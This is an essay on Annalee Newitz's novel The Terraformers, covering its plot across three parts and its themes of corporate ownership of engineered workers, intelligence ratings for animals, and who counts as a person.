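# Annalee Newitz's The Terraformers and the ownership of engineered minds

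## The book, its world and its story

*The Terraformers* is a science fiction novel by the American journalist and novelist Annalee Newitz, published by Tor Books on January 31, 2023. It takes place about 60,000 years from now on Sask-E, a planet owned by an interstellar real estate company called Verdance. The company also owns most of the planet's inhabitants, because it made them. They are humans of more than one species, animals that can talk or send text messages, and machines with minds. The story follows these workers over sixteen centuries as they free the planet from its owners.

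Newitz, who uses the pronoun they, was a journalist before becoming a novelist. Locus' *Annalee Newitz*, a profile and interview from January 2023, outlines their career. They finished a doctorate in English and American studies at Berkeley in 1998, and their dissertation became a book on capitalist monsters in American pop culture. They have written full-time since 1999, mostly about science and technology, and worked for a time as a policy analyst at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. In 2008 they founded io9, a website about science fiction, which they ran until it merged with the technology site Gizmodo in 2015.

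Newitz wrote two earlier novels, *Autonomous* (2017), about pharmaceuticals and robots, and *The Future of Another Timeline* (2019), about time travel and gender. In Francesca Rheannon's radio interview *Annalee Newitz' Revolutionary Space Opera, The Terraformers*, Newitz says they think of *Autonomous* as a kind of prequel to *The Terraformers*, set on the same timeline. Charlie Jane Anders, Newitz's partner and podcast co-host, says in Newitz and Anders' *Episode 124* that the society in *Autonomous* invents indenture for robots and then applies it to humans.

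### A settler epic about the workers

The idea for the book came from a friend, the poet Stephanie Burt. Newitz recalled in the Los Angeles Times' *How sci-fi writer Annalee Newitz turned to real-life scientists* (2023) that they were agonizing over what to write next when Burt suggested a story about nation building and what happens long after the revolution. Newitz had loved multigenerational epics since childhood. Many of the American ones, by writers such as Willa Cather, follow white settlers moving west, and Newitz told Locus that they had been thinking about how violent that movement was for the Indigenous people already living there.

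*The Terraformers* covers a long span of time, as such novels do, but it focuses on the workers who made the planet livable. Sask-E has no native people to drive out. "As much as possible it was a rock," Newitz said on the podcast. Instead, the workers lose their homes when a class of property owners arrives to claim the planet. Newitz wanted to foreground labor and compared the terraformers to the people who fill potholes and drive buses on Earth. Speaking to Cosmic Log, Newitz compared them more bluntly to "Amazon warehouse workers in space" (*Fiction looks into the far future of terraforming*, 2023).

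Newitz also changes the family saga, since nobody on Sask-E inherits by blood. Destry, the lead of the first part, becomes the mentor of a lead in the second, and Newitz described the lineage to Locus as one of intellectual and work mentorship. BookBrowse's review calls the later leads Destry's child and grandchild, an understandable mistake. Each generation hands the next an unfinished political project. In Science Friday's *In 'The Terraformers,' Science Fiction Reveals Real-World Challenges* (2023), Newitz called the book "the story of a very slow revolution." Elsewhere they call it a "deep revolution," after the geologists' term "deep time."

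### A copy of Earth, ten thousand years in the making

Terraforming a planet means rebuilding it until people from Earth can live there. In the backstory that Newitz worked out, Verdance finds a world that has lost most of its atmosphere, probably in a collision with another planet. The company then starts a carbon cycle to build up oxygen, which has reached the required 21 percent of the air when the novel opens. The remaining work is ecological. Rangers have planted millions of trees, whose roots break up sterile rock and speed the weathering that removes carbon from the air.

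On Earth the same change in the air took roughly half a billion years. David Catling, a planetary scientist whom Newitz consulted, thought it might take 10,000 with technology nobody has yet invented. Newitz used that figure in the book, where Verdance advertises a world "ten thousand years in the making." Campbell (2024), in *Review of The Terraformers*, gives the company forty thousand years, which contradicts the text. Campbell also complains, accurately, that the novel never asks what lived on Sask-E before. Newitz has said in interviews that the planet was bare rock, but a reader could reasonably want that in the novel.

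The whole plot depends on workers that Verdance built for the planet's early air, which had too little oxygen for ordinary human lungs. These were the Archaeans, a barrel-chested, human-like species. As oxygen slowly rose to suit later arrivals, the air would become unbreathable for the Archaeans, and the company expected them to die out on schedule.

Verdance is building for the luxury market and promises buyers the Pleistocene, the age of glacial cycles in which modern humans evolved. Some people in the League, the region of settled space around Sask-E, believe that nobody is fully human without having experienced such a landscape. Buyers must live there in a *Homo sapiens* body, which is sold with the land and makes the purchase very expensive. Newitz pokes fun at the product's authenticity. Armored fish from the Devonian period still swim in the seas, sail-backed relatives of early mammals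 live on land, and the northern forest's soil contains tropical microbes because they store carbon better. Ronnie Drake, the Verdance vice president who runs the project, has gills even though she prides herself on traditional Earth values.

The company left out plate tectonics, the movement of crustal plates that causes most earthquakes on Earth, because customers dislike earthquakes. Sask-E has volcanoes, but they stay in place for millions of years. One of them is important later in the story.

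In this world, engineers design every person's body, grow it in a tank and "decant" it. The new person is basically an adult, as Newitz explained in Literary Hub's *Annalee Newitz on Writing Stories That Reveal a Pathway* (2023). Families of some sort still exist, since Destry remembers a mother and father who protected her when she was new. She is about four hundred years old when the book begins, and one rich character lives for thousands of years on treatments that others cannot afford. The law treats a decanted worker as the company's product, and much of the novel tests the grounds for this.

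In *The Terraformers*, animals can be people. Science fiction has an older term, "uplift", for engineering an animal to have human-level intelligence, and *Exploring posturbanism in Annalee Newitz's The Terraformers* (Bay, 2024) applies it to the novel's moose. In the book, the practice goes back to the Farm Revolutions, a half-legendary upheaval on Earth. According to the characters' lore, four heroes named Sky, Beaver, Muskrat and Wasakeejack saved the world from apocalyptic floods by inventing a new form of agriculture, which they called the Great Bargain. As Newitz defines it, people learned to talk with other species so that those species could share in decisions about the land. Domesticated animals joined first, and other species followed over the millennia as their opinions became necessary.

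Newitz told Rheannon that they had imagined a fuller history, in which Indigenous land-back campaigners, pipeline protesters and scientists rebuilt civilization after rising seas had drowned much of it, on farms where the cows and goats had a say in how the place was run. Little of this appears in the novel. Campbell finds that frustrating because the narrator presents a legend, then occasionally repeats the phrase "Great Bargain" without ever showing how a new way of farming saved anybody. Newitz's defense is that the characters live so long after these events that they remember them as people now remember the biblical flood. This explains the vagueness, but a novel about founding things still leaves out almost all the politics of its own founding event.

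The same heroes founded the Environmental Rescue Team, or ERT. Its rangers are environmental engineers and first responders who keep ecosystems in balance and respond to fires, and they are somewhat like a religious order. The ERT is a public body with a campus on nearly every League world, and no company can own it. Ronnie, who sincerely believes in the Great Bargain and also wants to make money, got around this by building her own ERT on Sask-E and cutting it off from all communication with the rest. Destry belongs to Ronnie's ERT. She serves the land because she believes in it and Verdance because the law requires it, and for her first few centuries she has mostly managed to do both.

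### The dates

Reviewers have misread the novel's calendar, which counts years from the Farm Revolutions. The opening year, 59,006, is therefore not AD 59,006. The Los Angeles Times' *In a new 'galaxy brain' novel, it's AD 59,000* (2023) makes that mistake in its headline and later puts the story only "thirty-odd millennia" ahead. Newitz places *Autonomous* just before or during the Farm Revolutions, and the review site Mal Warwick on Books gives 2144 as the year in which that novel is set. As a rough conversion, this would put the first chapter of *The Terraformers* a little after AD 61,000.

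The three parts open in 59,006, 59,706 and 60,610, according to Mal Warwick on Books, and Cosmic Log also mentions the last of these years. The first and last openings are therefore 1,604 years apart. Newitz has given inconsistent figures for the story's length. They told Locus that it runs from 60,000 to 65,000 years ahead, which would triple its length, and in one podcast episode they gave it as both a thousand years and 1,500.

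### "Settlers"

The Terraformers opens with Destry Thomas on patrol in the northern forest with Whistle, a flying moose who is her mount and closest companion and who speaks by text message. Implants connect her to sensors scattered over the soil and plants, so she can read the land by touching it. She finds a pale man roasting a hare over a campfire, beside a cabin built from her trees. He is a remote, a living body with no mind of its own, which its owner operates from probably thousands of light-years away. The owner tells her through this body that the ecosystem is his birthright, and she repeatedly asks him to leave. When he remarks that some moose jerky would complete the experience, she shoots the remote between the eyes, composts it along with the cabin, and deletes the last few minutes from the forest's memory.

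The cover-up fails. Ronnie's hologram appears at the foot of Destry's bed and tells her that the remote belonged to the son of an investor, who is threatening to sue. To escape her boss's scrutiny, Destry goes with her old friend Nil, another ranger, to investigate a collapsed lava tube at a southern volcano. Under it they discover Spider City, where the Archaeans have been living all along in air that suits them.

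The city is the novel's first working alternative to Verdance. Its people take turns doing the farm work and get their power from the volcano's heat. Bay quotes the rule that in an emergency any person can call a council meeting within the hour. Newitz told Rheannon that the losing side of every vote gets a concession, so the most bitter arguments are about what the losers will get. Naked mole rats and other animals live in the city as equals.

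Verdance is rerouting a river to please future clients, which would take away the city's water. Destry sides with the Archaeans. A river geologist had told Newitz that cooling lava can dam a river and divert it, and the rebels engineer an eruption to do this. The city has also kept machinery from an early stage of terraforming that can move the planet's crust. Verdance attacks from orbit with lasers. But earthquakes would make the planet worth much less to a real estate company, and under that threat Verdance signs a treaty that lets Spider City govern itself. According to Mercik's *Terraformers by Annalee Newitz*, the company honors the treaty, but nobody off the planet knows it exists.

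### "Public Works"

Seven hundred years later, Sask-E has cities, one with a million people, but no good way to travel between them. Misha, a *Homo sapiens* ranger whom Destry trained, leads a team planning a transit network for the planet. His teammates are a robot, an angry cyborg cow named Zest, and Sulfur, an Archaean engineer from Spider City. Misha and Sulfur fall in love, although he is still Verdance's property and the company has turned his whole body into a surveillance device.

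This part has the most office politics. Ronnie wants railroad tracks. According to Mal Warwick on Books, she expects fixed lines to serve the planet badly once new cities spring up, so that passengers will turn to private operators and Verdance can stop paying for public transit within a century or two. Cylindra, a former Verdance executive whom Ronnie fired, opposes the tracks largely because Ronnie thought of them. She now manages the holdings of Emerald, a rival company that owns most of the cities. During the survey, the team, which includes a cow, visits a corporate dairy farm and is horrified to see cows with hardly any mind left.

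The answer comes from Spider City, where Sulfur's colleagues build flying trains that need no track and can change their routes as the cities change. The trains are people, and they will govern themselves. Their makers give them doors for bodies of every size and a ramp for the mole rats. Emerald approves the plan without thinking through how self-governing trains might affect its claim on the planet. The part ends as the first train comes to life.

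### "Gentrifiers"

The last part begins nine centuries later, and its hero is one of these trains, Scrubjay, who has flown the same scenic route for hundreds of years and carries thousands of passengers on a single run. Newitz told Locus that Scrubjay is the brainchild of Misha and Sulfur and "in some sense, the literal child." Scrubjay befriends Moose, a homeless cat who works as a journalist, and they eventually become lovers.

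Moose lost his home because Emerald is evicting everyone who is not *Homo sapiens* from its cities. La Ronge, the garden city where Destry used to live, is now on sale to offworld investors as "Forest View." As protests spread, the company fires on its own neighborhoods from orbit, and the trains fly the survivors out. By this time the treaty that Destry lived through is ancient history. Scrubjay and Moose search old legal records and discover that the sale of bodies to settlers depends on a fraud about who owns the genes, which gives the planet's inhabitants a way to fight back without killing anyone.

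The machinery that could crack the planet's crust has survived, and some people in Spider City want to use it, even though the earthquakes would hurt their own city and its allies. The city and the trains vote against using it and instead apply to the League for recognition as the governments of a public planet.

The corporations lose control, but Newitz does not present this as a complete solution. *A Different Bargain with Nature* (Haines, 2023) quotes a closing passage in which the new governments "would take every possible shape, and none would be anywhere near perfect." In La Ronge, people are talking about forming their own government. Some want to let residents of any species buy property, while others want everyone in the city to own all of it together.

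## How a company comes to own the people it makes

Verdance claims to own its workers because it paid to make every living thing on Sask-E. The company reasons that whoever pays to make a thing owns it, even if the thing turns out to be a person.

In *The Terraformers* (Newitz, 2023), Ronnie likes to remind Verdance's staff that the company paid for the planet, "including its biological labor force." Everything there except the rocks, the water and the magnetic field is part of Verdance's "proprietary ecosystem development kit," which legally makes Destry and Whistle company property. The company did not make the three exceptions, so its ownership of the rest seems to be based on having made it. That principle cannot explain how Verdance came to own the planet underneath, which matters because the first big fight in the book is over a river.

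Verdance makes most of its human-like workers from standard templates. The law clearly lets the company use these workers however it wants. It forbids its workers to leave the atmosphere and blocks their contact with other worlds. Even Destry, who loathes Ronnie, thinks the company has a right to keep its workforce focused in this way.

A council meeting of the rangers shows how far that right extends. Destry has always believed that her parents died in a chemical reactor explosion. According to Reboil's *The Terraformers*, a set of chapter notes on a reader's wiki, she learns at the meeting that they had quit their jobs to live out their lives away from the city, and that Verdance killed them with a laser from orbit. A colleague had doctored the report. Rangers loyal to the company say that her parents broke their contract, and that Verdance had the right to kill them because it had paid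 to create them. These justifications are hard to reconcile, because a contract requires two parties who could each have refused, while an owner can dispose of its property without anyone's agreement. The ownership argument would also allow Verdance to kill the rangers who make it.

An owner can redesign the next model, too. In Newitz's *Barriers*, an excerpt from the second part of the novel, a robot called Rocket says that after the murders Verdance changed the templates of many life forms. Misha comes from one of the new designs. Sensors under his skin report to the company, and Rocket calls his body "a living surveillance system owned by Verdance." Sulfur has a friend make a thin microbial film that blocks the signals, and wraps Misha in it before they have sex, so that Verdance can't record him for that one evening.

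### Ten years, or forever

Newitz had already written a milder version of this argument into *Autonomous*, set earlier on the same timeline. FoAM's *Autonomous*, a collection of passages from that novel, includes its legal history. A company that builds a robot may own it for up to ten years to offset the cost. Courts establish human rights for artificial beings with human-level intelligence, but companies can still own them, and a wave of legislation sets out the rights of indentured robots. After a decade of court battles, humans gain the right to become indentured too, on the reasoning that if owners may indenture the equals of humans, they may also indenture humans.

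In practice, the ten years can become twenty. Paladin, a military robot, might wait that long for its autonomy key and will more likely die first. Newitz told the magazine Lightspeed that the key works like a password, giving a robot full access to its own mind so it can change its own programs. Nussbaum (2018), in *A Political History of the Future*, notes that very few robots live long enough to get a key. The supposed protections for humans are just as weak. Special schools buy the children of poor families and train them to be submissive.

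Still, the older rule gives the worker's debt to the maker a ten-year limit, at least on paper. Verdance has dropped that limit, though it is unclear how this came about. Destry is nearly four hundred, so under the older rule she would have worked off her cost about forty times over. The company could reply that terraforming is slow and that it has only just opened bidding for plots when the novel begins. That excuse no longer holds seven centuries later, when Emerald is buying up cities, settlers are building on their plots, and Misha is still property.

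Opponents of human indenture in *Autonomous* argue that nobody should own humans because nobody paid to make them. Parents could dispute that premise, and the argument concedes that robots can be owned. It also wouldn't protect anyone on Sask-E, where engineers build everybody. Ronnie is a custom design, and somebody must have paid for her gills. If paying for a person were enough to own them, somebody would presumably own her. She may differ from Destry only because rich people can pay for their own bodies, which would explain why she is free and Destry is not, but wouldn't justify it.

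Verdance paid for the work, but Destry and her fellow rangers planted the trees, and it angers her that the trespasser in the first chapter thinks he can "chew through their labor." Her view resembles John Locke's account of property, in which people gain title to land by working it. But Locke assumed that everybody owns their own person, which Verdance's workers do not.

Newitz opens many of the chapters with mottoes from the ERT's handbook, and one of them gives a different rule: "Don't build a person if you do not intend to be their ally." On this view, making somebody does create a special tie, but the maker is the one who owes something. Good parents already behave this way. The rule is probably the best reply to Verdance in the book.

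### The rangers nobody may own

Destry's own status is unclear. She is company property in the first chapter, but in the second Newitz writes that ERT rangers "couldn't technically be owned by Verdance, or anyone." Destry cannot reconcile the two and attributes the arrangement to some "twisted, legal logic" of Ronnie's. Newitz was not much more specific in the Locus interview, saying that the rangers had been enlisted "in a sketchy way."

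Perhaps an ERT that a company builds for itself is not legally the ERT, and its rangers have the title without the protection. Or perhaps they are genuine members and Verdance is breaking the law, but nobody who could enforce it knows that they exist. The secrecy slightly favors the second reading. Developers routinely keep unfinished planets off public maps, so hiding Sask-E proves little. But Destry also notices how convenient it is for Ronnie that no other ERT campus seems to have heard of Destry's, and a company sure that it owned its rangers would have less reason to care. Campbell asks how Destry can know about the ERT's protection when the company has cut her off from other worlds. Plausibly, Verdance let the rangers keep the handbook and its lore.

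The ERT exemption protects the office more than the person. After the shooting, Destry fears that an angry investor could get her thrown out of the ERT, and she would presumably lose whatever protection she has along with the job. The technicians and farmers who live in the same city never had any protection. Under League law, then, paying to make somebody is already not always enough to own them, but the exception is for a respected public order, on grounds that a farmer could not use.

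### Why not drones?

Campbell also asks the more basic question of why a company that can build a planet would staff it with beings who have something like free will, when drones or AI could maintain the ecosystem.

Ronnie's beliefs partly explain why Verdance makes people to do this work instead of using machines. Destry remembers a training video in which Ronnie told newly decanted rangers that only *Homo sapiens* could truly nurture the "terroir" of an Earthlike world, a winemaking term for the character a place gives its wine. Verdance sells what Destry sardonically calls artisanal planets, and human labor may be part of what customers pay for. Ronnie's faith in the Great Bargain matters too, since unthinking machines would have no opinions to offer.

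The opening scene suggests a practical reason for Verdance to make workers who can use judgment. The company already has thousands of tiny sensors all over the forest, which vote on what they detect. When Destry, a ranger, consults them, they detect that a *Homo sapiens* has been in the region for eight days and connect him with the missing trees and small mammals. But the network has done nothing to stop him. It takes Destry to smell the smoke and decide that he has to go. Her judgment also has drawbacks for an employer, because she then shoots an expensive toy belonging to an investor's son and deletes the evidence.

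This explanation works fairly well for the rangers but badly for everyone else. Ronnie's ideas about terroir do not explain why Verdance needs thinking beings on its construction sites. The company also has mindless remotes, which it sends to fight Spider City and which could presumably dig ditches. Workers with minds might be cheaper, since remotes are expensive and need operators, but the book gives no prices, so Campbell's objection mostly stands. The two drones that greet Whistle in La Ronge share a consciousness, have friends, and later marry a door, so Verdance would still own persons if it used drones instead.

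### One kind of body, bought or owned

Haines credits Newitz with facing the resemblance to transatlantic slavery. Verdance owns the terraformers, ranks them by intelligence, grades their work and exterminates them when they revolt. Virginia law offers another parallel. From 1662, it gave a child the status of its mother, so a slaveholder also owned the children of the women he owned. He could count a birth as production, much as Verdance counts a decanting.

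Verdance owns Destry even though she is *Homo sapiens*, the species on which the company has built its entire sales pitch. Defenders of slavery often denied that the people they held were fully human, but Verdance doesn't need that claim to own her.

Verdance's ownership of its workers is stranger because its buyers must live in *Homo sapiens* bodies too. Destry has had such a body for four centuries. A customer who pays a fortune for one becomes a landowner, while Destry was equipment when she woke up in hers, and the only difference is who paid for the body. Customers' bodies also get more protection than workers' lives. The father of a customer threatens to sue when Destry shoots his child's mindless remote, but a colleague falsifies the report when Verdance kills Destry's parents.

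Verdance's claim to own its workers looks stronger than a slaveholder's in one respect. The Atlantic trade began with kidnapping, and every later claim of ownership depended on it. Verdance seems to have kidnapped nobody, and its workers had no earlier freedom to lose because they did not exist until the company built them. Someone who thinks slavery was wrong only because of the kidnapping would have no grounds to object to Verdance's ownership.

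### A treaty won by threat

The Archaeans, whom Verdance built to die out as the air improved, are a harder case for the company. In the second part, Cylindra, who designed their templates, tells Sulfur that they were meant to bond with the land and go extinct once it changed, but a bug made them bond with hot rock instead. If an owner may do anything with its property, it may also decide when to dispose of it. On this reasoning, Ronnie treats the Archaeans' survival as the crime of disobeying an extinction order.

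By the time Destry meets the Archaeans, however, Verdance has not paid to make one in centuries. The founders of Spider City ran away, and the city has been growing its own people. Bay quotes a scene in which a naked mole rat named Dash shows off a new Archaean who is almost ready to leave the tank. Spider City paid to make that person. If ownership depends on who paid, Verdance has no claim, and it would have to argue instead that it owns the design and therefore every copy. Sulfur is privately uneasy about the design, because the city still makes people who need special air, but has never asked why it does.

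The negotiations over the Eel River don't settle any of this. The city wins because it can threaten the real estate with earthquakes. Reboil says it would trigger them with heating filaments that early terraformers installed in the planet's crust to start the carbon cycle, and that the Archaeans still test regularly. Ronnie grants the city self-rule but concedes no principle. She insists that Destry remain Verdance's slave, and tells her that the Archaeans will all eventually die for their disobedience. Seven centuries later, Sulfur and Rocket still owe two months of work under the treaty.

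Signing a treaty is arguably a form of recognition, since nobody makes treaties with equipment. Ronnie seems to see the danger. She fears for her career, so she decides never to publish the treaty and hopes that the Archaeans will leave for jobs in other settlements until it lapses. At a meeting with other executives, she also accepts a proposal to market them to buyers as a simulation of the Neanderthals, whom humans supposedly hunted down on Earth. According to the motto of the treaty chapter, land treaties fail when people make them in secret or without everyone's full consent. Ronnie keeps the treaty secret until Cylindra leaks it, and Verdance fires her.

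Self-rule won in this way lasts as long as the threat does. Spider City keeps its filaments and remains free, but the treaty does not help Misha, who has no filaments.

### Stolen genes

In the third part, the dispute shifts from payment to the origin of Verdance's human templates. Verdance bought them from GeneTrix, a company that has since closed, and they are sold to settlers as pure *Homo sapiens*. Moose, the journalist cat, discovers that they come from stolen germlines, the inheritable genetic material engineers use to build a body.

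tamaranth (2025), in a review titled *The Terraformers*, quotes the novel's account of where the human germline came from. Researchers found it in an ancient biobank that had been moldering in a museum basement. Archaeologists think the bank had some ritual use, because people back then would send in their genetic material and have analysts tell their fortunes by sorting it into groups like "West African" or "European." This is a joke about mail-order ancestry tests. It also means that the purest bodies money can buy descend from people who sent off a sample and presumably never agreed to become a product line.

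So Verdance's title does begin with a theft, as the slaveholder's began with a kidnapping. Legally this is a disaster for the corporations, because many of Verdance's and Emerald's contracts depend on the templates. But the theft shows only that Verdance was the wrong owner, not that persons cannot be property. If GeneTrix had acquired the germline honestly, this objection would disappear and Misha would be no freer. The discovery also concerns only human templates. Moose has found nothing about the genes of other animals, and a robot like Rocket has no germline.

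Enslaved Americans who sued for their freedom faced a similar limit. Many argued that they descended from a free woman, and some won, because a court that accepted slavery could still find that a particular owner had no valid claim. Such a ruling freed the plaintiff but left slavery in place. Scrubjay and Moose have the same practical reason to argue about title, because League law evidently prohibits theft, though it has allowed people to be owned.

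Newitz goes somewhat further in the closing pages. Haines quotes a description of the planet as rock and biomass "stolen and re-stolen" so often that even its microbes have a doubtful origin. Haines also asks whether the workers are pure commodities or products of a messier evolutionary history, and the novel clearly favors the second answer. Verdance made its workers by editing genomes that had evolved over billions of years, so its claim to have paid for their making was always inflated. This is a better objection than fraud, because honest bookkeeping would not answer it. But it still depends on where the genomes came from, so a company that designed a mind from scratch could accept the objection and still keep ownership of the mind.

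The ending settles the market in bodies but leaves land ownership undecided. Bay quotes a line about *Homo sapiens* residents in their "now-worthless public bodies," which nobody can sell at a premium any longer. "Public" is an odd word, since one might have hoped that each body would belong to the person living in it. The two proposals for land under discussion in La Ronge are to let every species buy property or to have the whole city own it jointly. Both would end the privilege that came with a *Homo sapiens* body, but they differ on whether anybody should own land privately.

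## Who counts as a person: rated animals, talking doors and flying trains

Verdance owns its workers and ranks them. Most have an intelligence assessment (InAss) rating, which determines whether others treat them as people, ride them or hardly listen to them. Newitz told Literary Hub that characters use this abbreviation to mock anyone who believes in the ratings. An interstellar agency regulates the system. Any community may use it, and some refuse.

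Newitz described the classes to Rheannon. Beings with the human rating can say whatever they like. Mounts, such as moose, horses and cows, have a limiter in the brain that restricts them to words of one syllable, except for names. The Blessed can speak only about their work, which supposedly makes them more productive. Newitz lists "animal" as another low rank but doesn't describe its limiter.

In the opening chapters, Newitz follows the rule for mounts without explaining it. Whistle texts "Looks bad, Destry" and "Should we sleep here?", and her name is the only word he sends that has more than one syllable. He can't talk aloud because Verdance gave him the mouth of a Pleistocene moose. The narrator remarks that he has a limited vocabulary, which a first-time reader will probably take as a fact about moose. The narrator also describes his affection for Destry, and says a carpet of pinecones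 behind her makes him want to nuzzle her even more. He has friends in the city whom he never mentions to her. Verdance wouldn't classify him as a person, though Destry is fairly sure he understands the forest as well as she does.

### Speech or thought

Newitz insists that a limiter changes what somebody can say but not how they think. Mounts can reason about evidence and about right and wrong as well as anyone else. The limiter makes them sound foolish so that workers with the human rating won't mind riding them. The "assessment" doesn't measure anything, because engineers choose Whistle's rank before he exists and then damage his speech so that he seems to deserve it.

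Newitz told Rheannon that they had in mind the old pseudoscience that ranks racial groups by intelligence. The Los Angeles Times reviewer also reads the ratings as a portrait of casual bigotry. Newitz compares the limiters to depriving a group of literacy, which makes it harder for its members to express themselves. The rulers on Sask-E come to believe that the beings they have silenced really are stupid.

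Campbell instead says that Verdance limits sentience itself, leaving each animal only enough to do its job. His best evidence is the corporate dairy farm that the transit team visits in the second part, where the cows seem to have hardly any mind left. But according to Reboil's notes on that chapter, Zest meets a mute cow, and a limiter could stop a cow from speaking without making her less intelligent. If so, the farm is even worse than Campbell thinks, because the cows would understand their situation and be unable to tell anyone.

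The following chapter supports Newitz. A group of naked mole rats asks the bioengineer Zest to debug the intelligence settings in Verdance's earthworm templates, and she removes the language limiters. One mole rat explains that the worms had already been clever enough to solve the traveling mammal problem but couldn't talk about their discoveries. The name is a pun on the traveling salesman problem, a puzzle about finding the shortest route through a set of stops. Since the worms had found their solution with the limiters in place, the limiters can't have determined how well they thought.

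So Newitz is right about the worms and the mounts. Campbell may still be right about the dairy cows, since a template with intelligence settings could presumably produce a less intelligent animal if a company wanted one. Zest then removes limiters from other local workers, and Misha accepts this as long as they aren't Verdance's slaves. This excludes the workers Verdance owns, who have the strongest reason to want their limiters removed.

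The reader wliu, on the review site StoryGraph, asks why the mounts don't just say that they are people. The limiter would block "person" and "human", which have two syllables, but it would allow "I think as well as you do". Zest also knows how limiters work, so they can hardly be a secret.

After the battle with Verdance, Whistle has a serious head injury. Among his last words before surgery is the long name of a hero from the old legends of revolt, which he can say because the limiter on his speech allows names. He means it as defiance of the limiter, but Destry thinks he is telling her that he likes the story. In the review *The Terraformers, by Annalee Newitz*, rotheche calls the scene one of the most heartbreaking in the book.

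If Whistle's closest friend can misunderstand him like this, a stranger could easily mistake a mount's claim to be a person for a child's boast. Common knowledge of the limiters might not help either. Slavery's defenders called enslaved people naturally inferior even though several American states banned teaching them to read, which would have been pointless if they couldn't learn. Destry may share the blame for Whistle's limits. Reboil's notes suggest, with a question mark, that she chose them herself and now regrets it. Midnight, another moose, defends her and blames Verdance for disabling him from the start.

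### Everyone alive

Spider City does not use the ratings. Newitz summed up the city's rule to Rheannon: "If you're alive, you're a person." They added that a rock probably isn't a person, though some of the city's philosophers might argue about that.

Being a person there means having a say in government. The city council's members change often, and its meetings are open to everyone. Every member must attend emergency sessions, by remote link if necessary. Bay quotes the novel's name for this system, "coalition democracy." The river treaty required a three-quarters majority and the usual concession to the losing side.

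Such concessions can be severe. According to Reboil, Destry's fellow rangers in La Ronge follow a similar procedure when they vote on whether to tell Verdance about the hidden city. Her side wins and the city stays secret, but as a concession to the losers, Destry and her allies must leave Verdance for good.

Taken literally, the city's rule would count every living thing as a person, including the microgreens its residents eat, the plants they burn off around their mountain to clear the land, and the sheets of living microbes they print to wrap around a lover. Nobody seems to count these as people. The rule would also exclude robots, at least in a biologist's sense of "alive," though the city plainly includes them.

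"Alive" probably means having a mind. Destry uses the word this way in the first chapter, when she gives up talking to the trespasser's remote "as if he were alive." The remote is a body with no mind of its own, though it is chewing a hare at the time. On this reading, anyone with a mind is a person, however that mind compares with others. This is a much better rule than Verdance's, but somebody still has to decide who has a mind. The ERT handbook includes the caution that "Rivers might turn out to be people." Haines thinks Newitz takes this idea seriously in the first part of the novel by treating the river as a partner with a history and inclinations, even though it can't talk.

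The two rules differ most over a being that really does think less well than the others. Verdance would give it a low rank. Newitz mainly objects that the ratings are fake because all these beings are equally smart. That wouldn't help somebody who wasn't, and could even suggest that an accurate rating would be fair. Spider City's rule does protect such a being, because it sets no minimum. But someone who couldn't follow an argument would struggle in a council that makes decisions by arguing, and would probably need another resident to speak for them. Another of the handbook's mottoes is that you can't measure a person's intentions but can measure their contributions, which would disadvantage anybody who had little to contribute.

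Newitz comes close to this case but doesn't really address it. Creatures on Sask-E that seem stupid, like Whistle and the worms, generally turn out to be intelligent but prevented from expressing it. The dairy cows are the most likely exception, but nobody can ask them. rotheche wonders whether unaltered cows are people too, or at least potential people. The same question applies to the wild hares of the northern forest. Destry says that the trespasser was "murdering small mammals," and she defends them as part of an ecosystem, but they don't take part in council meetings. Since species join the Great Bargain when the rangers need their opinions, a species with no useful opinions might never join.

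Adee (2023), in *Animal uprising*, a review for New Scientist, credits Newitz with asking whose intelligence serves as the template when engineers give animals and robots self-awareness. In the novel, the template is mostly human. Newitz told Locus that the book's animals have "human-equivalent intelligence," and the worms prove theirs on a human puzzle. SFcrowsnest's *The Terraformers by Annalee Newitz (book review)* finds the animal and machine minds familiar rather than distinctly alien. Campbell is harsher, complaining that all the characters, whatever their species, think like self-consciously progressive young Westerners of today.

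Newitz told The Stranger, a Seattle newspaper, that they wrote these characters this way because they wanted readers to imagine the environment as someone who sits at the table and talks to us. A moose whose thoughts no human could follow would be of little use for that. But this makes a place at the table depend on conversation, which seems hard on creatures that will never be good at it.

The character whose mind differs most from the others' may be Misha, a *Homo sapiens*. He can't shut out the planet's sensor networks, a condition that Reboil calls a sensory disorder, and he tires easily after long periods in them. Zest's body blocks the signals, so he rides her and stays near her when he can. His friends plan around the condition and never treat it as a measure of his intelligence.

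### Drones, a door and a cow

The drones Hellfire&Crisp have two cat-sized bodies and one consciousness. Newitz jokes that it is hard to say whether they are a singular or plural "they." If a person is a mind, Hellfire&Crisp are one person and should presumably get one vote.

Seven centuries later, in the excerpt *Barriers*, Hellfire&Crisp greet Zest from a door in the side of Spider Mountain. They have married Jaguar, a door Destry's party met in the first part, and the couple now run access control for the whole city. Their voices follow the visitors up the tunnel through speakers in the walls, until Hellfire&Crisp leave, swearing, because somebody can't operate a valve. Off duty, they still race in drone bodies. Nobody doubts that they are the same people Zest used to know, so a person in this novel can evidently outlast any particular body. Jaguar shows what it would mean for equipment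 to be a person, since Jaguar has opinions about visitors, unlike an ordinary door that opens for whoever has the key.

The robot Rocket is moose-shaped at first and works as another ranger's research partner. By the second part, Rocket has a shimmering metal shell, stands taller than Misha, and adds sound effects to conversation, including a sad horn for Sulfur's love life. Rocket and Sulfur have been friends for three hundred years. The Boring Fleet, a group of tunneling machines, digs the city's streets. One of its members, Crusher, takes Destry down through rock and magma to show her how to redirect a flow.

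Other bots live deeper, in the planet's mantle, the hot rock beneath the crust. Like the Archaeans, they were supposed to go extinct but chose to survive. They are some of the most powerful people on Sask-E because they control the eruption that diverts the river and still maintain the machinery that frightened Verdance into signing the treaty.

Zest, the flying cyborg cow, does a mount's job when she carries Misha and Sulfur across the continent, but she talks and texts in words of any length and says she has "been dreaming of those microgreens." Whatever her original rating, no mount's limiter restricts her now. Being ridden doesn't seem to be an insult in itself, but Verdance degrades Whistle by assigning him the job and then damaging his speech to make the arrangement look natural.

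### Making a train

The flying trains carry more people than any mount, and their makers argued beforehand about whether it was right to make them.

Rocket favored anti-gravity transport from early on, using the same invented material that lets Whistle fly. According to Reboil, Misha said that only people should control it. Rocket eventually proposed making the vehicles people, which would meet Misha's condition. But Misha objected again, because he thought designing people to be workers was complicated and morally hazardous. The Boring Fleet's representatives replied that the trains would not have to be slaves. The trains could choose to write software or design games, though the Fleet hoped they would choose to carry passengers.

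That hope troubled Misha. He later apologizes to Sulfur for opposing the trains and explains that he was afraid of making people to fulfill a corporate contract, as Ronnie had made him to collect information. Sulfur promises to protect them from Verdance. After two months' compulsory service under the treaty, Sulfur can claim a reward and asks to become a parent of the trains. While one train is still growing, part of its living frame squeezes Sulfur's finger before attaching itself to a rib.

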